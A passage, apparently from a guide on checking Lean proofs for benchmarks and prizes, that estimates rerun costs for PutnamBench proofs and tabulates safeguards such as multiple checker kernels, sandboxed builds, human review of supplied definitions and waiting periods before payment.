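The organiser's rerun is the most important of these, and it takes little compute. Böving's early timing for Comparator was 20 seconds per proof. At that rate, checking proofs of all 672 PutnamBench problems would take less than four hours on one processor core. Aleph's proofs average 924 lines and may take longer, but checking them would still take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to find them.

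### Additional rules for prizes

Money gives people a reason to search for obscure flaws, so a prize needs all of the rules above and several more:

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Before opening, have independent experts read the statement and strong provers try to prove it, disprove it and derive a contradiction from its hypotheses | The organiser owes money for a triviality |
| State who gets paid if the official statement turns out to be wrong | An entrant who proved exactly what was asked has no clear claim |
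| Add con-ron to the required kernels, and investigate any disagreement | One bug in both Lean's kernel and nanoda wins the prize |
| Build on a disposable virtual machine with no network, and check the export elsewhere | Submitted code takes over the machine that decides the payment |
| Have a person review every definition that the entrant supplies | The "answer" merely restates the question |
| Record a hash and a time for each submission, with a rule for late ones | Two entrants dispute who was first |
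| Release the proof to reviewers and wait before paying | A flaw comes to light after the money has gone |
| Pay for private reports of checker flaws, and suspend awards until someone has rechecked the pending proofs | The person who finds a flaw uses it to claim the prize |

A person needs to review supplied definitions, because Comparator doesn't check whether their content is sensible. LeanEval's security policy relies on the people reviewing a new problem to notice if its theorem leaves a definition too open. A prize organiser should also have someone review the winning definition when it arrives, since it may exploit a reading that no earlier reviewer thought of.

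The waiting period should depend on the proof's length. For a few hundred lines, a week may be enough for experienced Lean users to notice suspicious code. A proof with millions of lines needs longer, and reviewers will have to rely more on automated tests, such as trying to convert the exported declarations back into ordinary Lean source.
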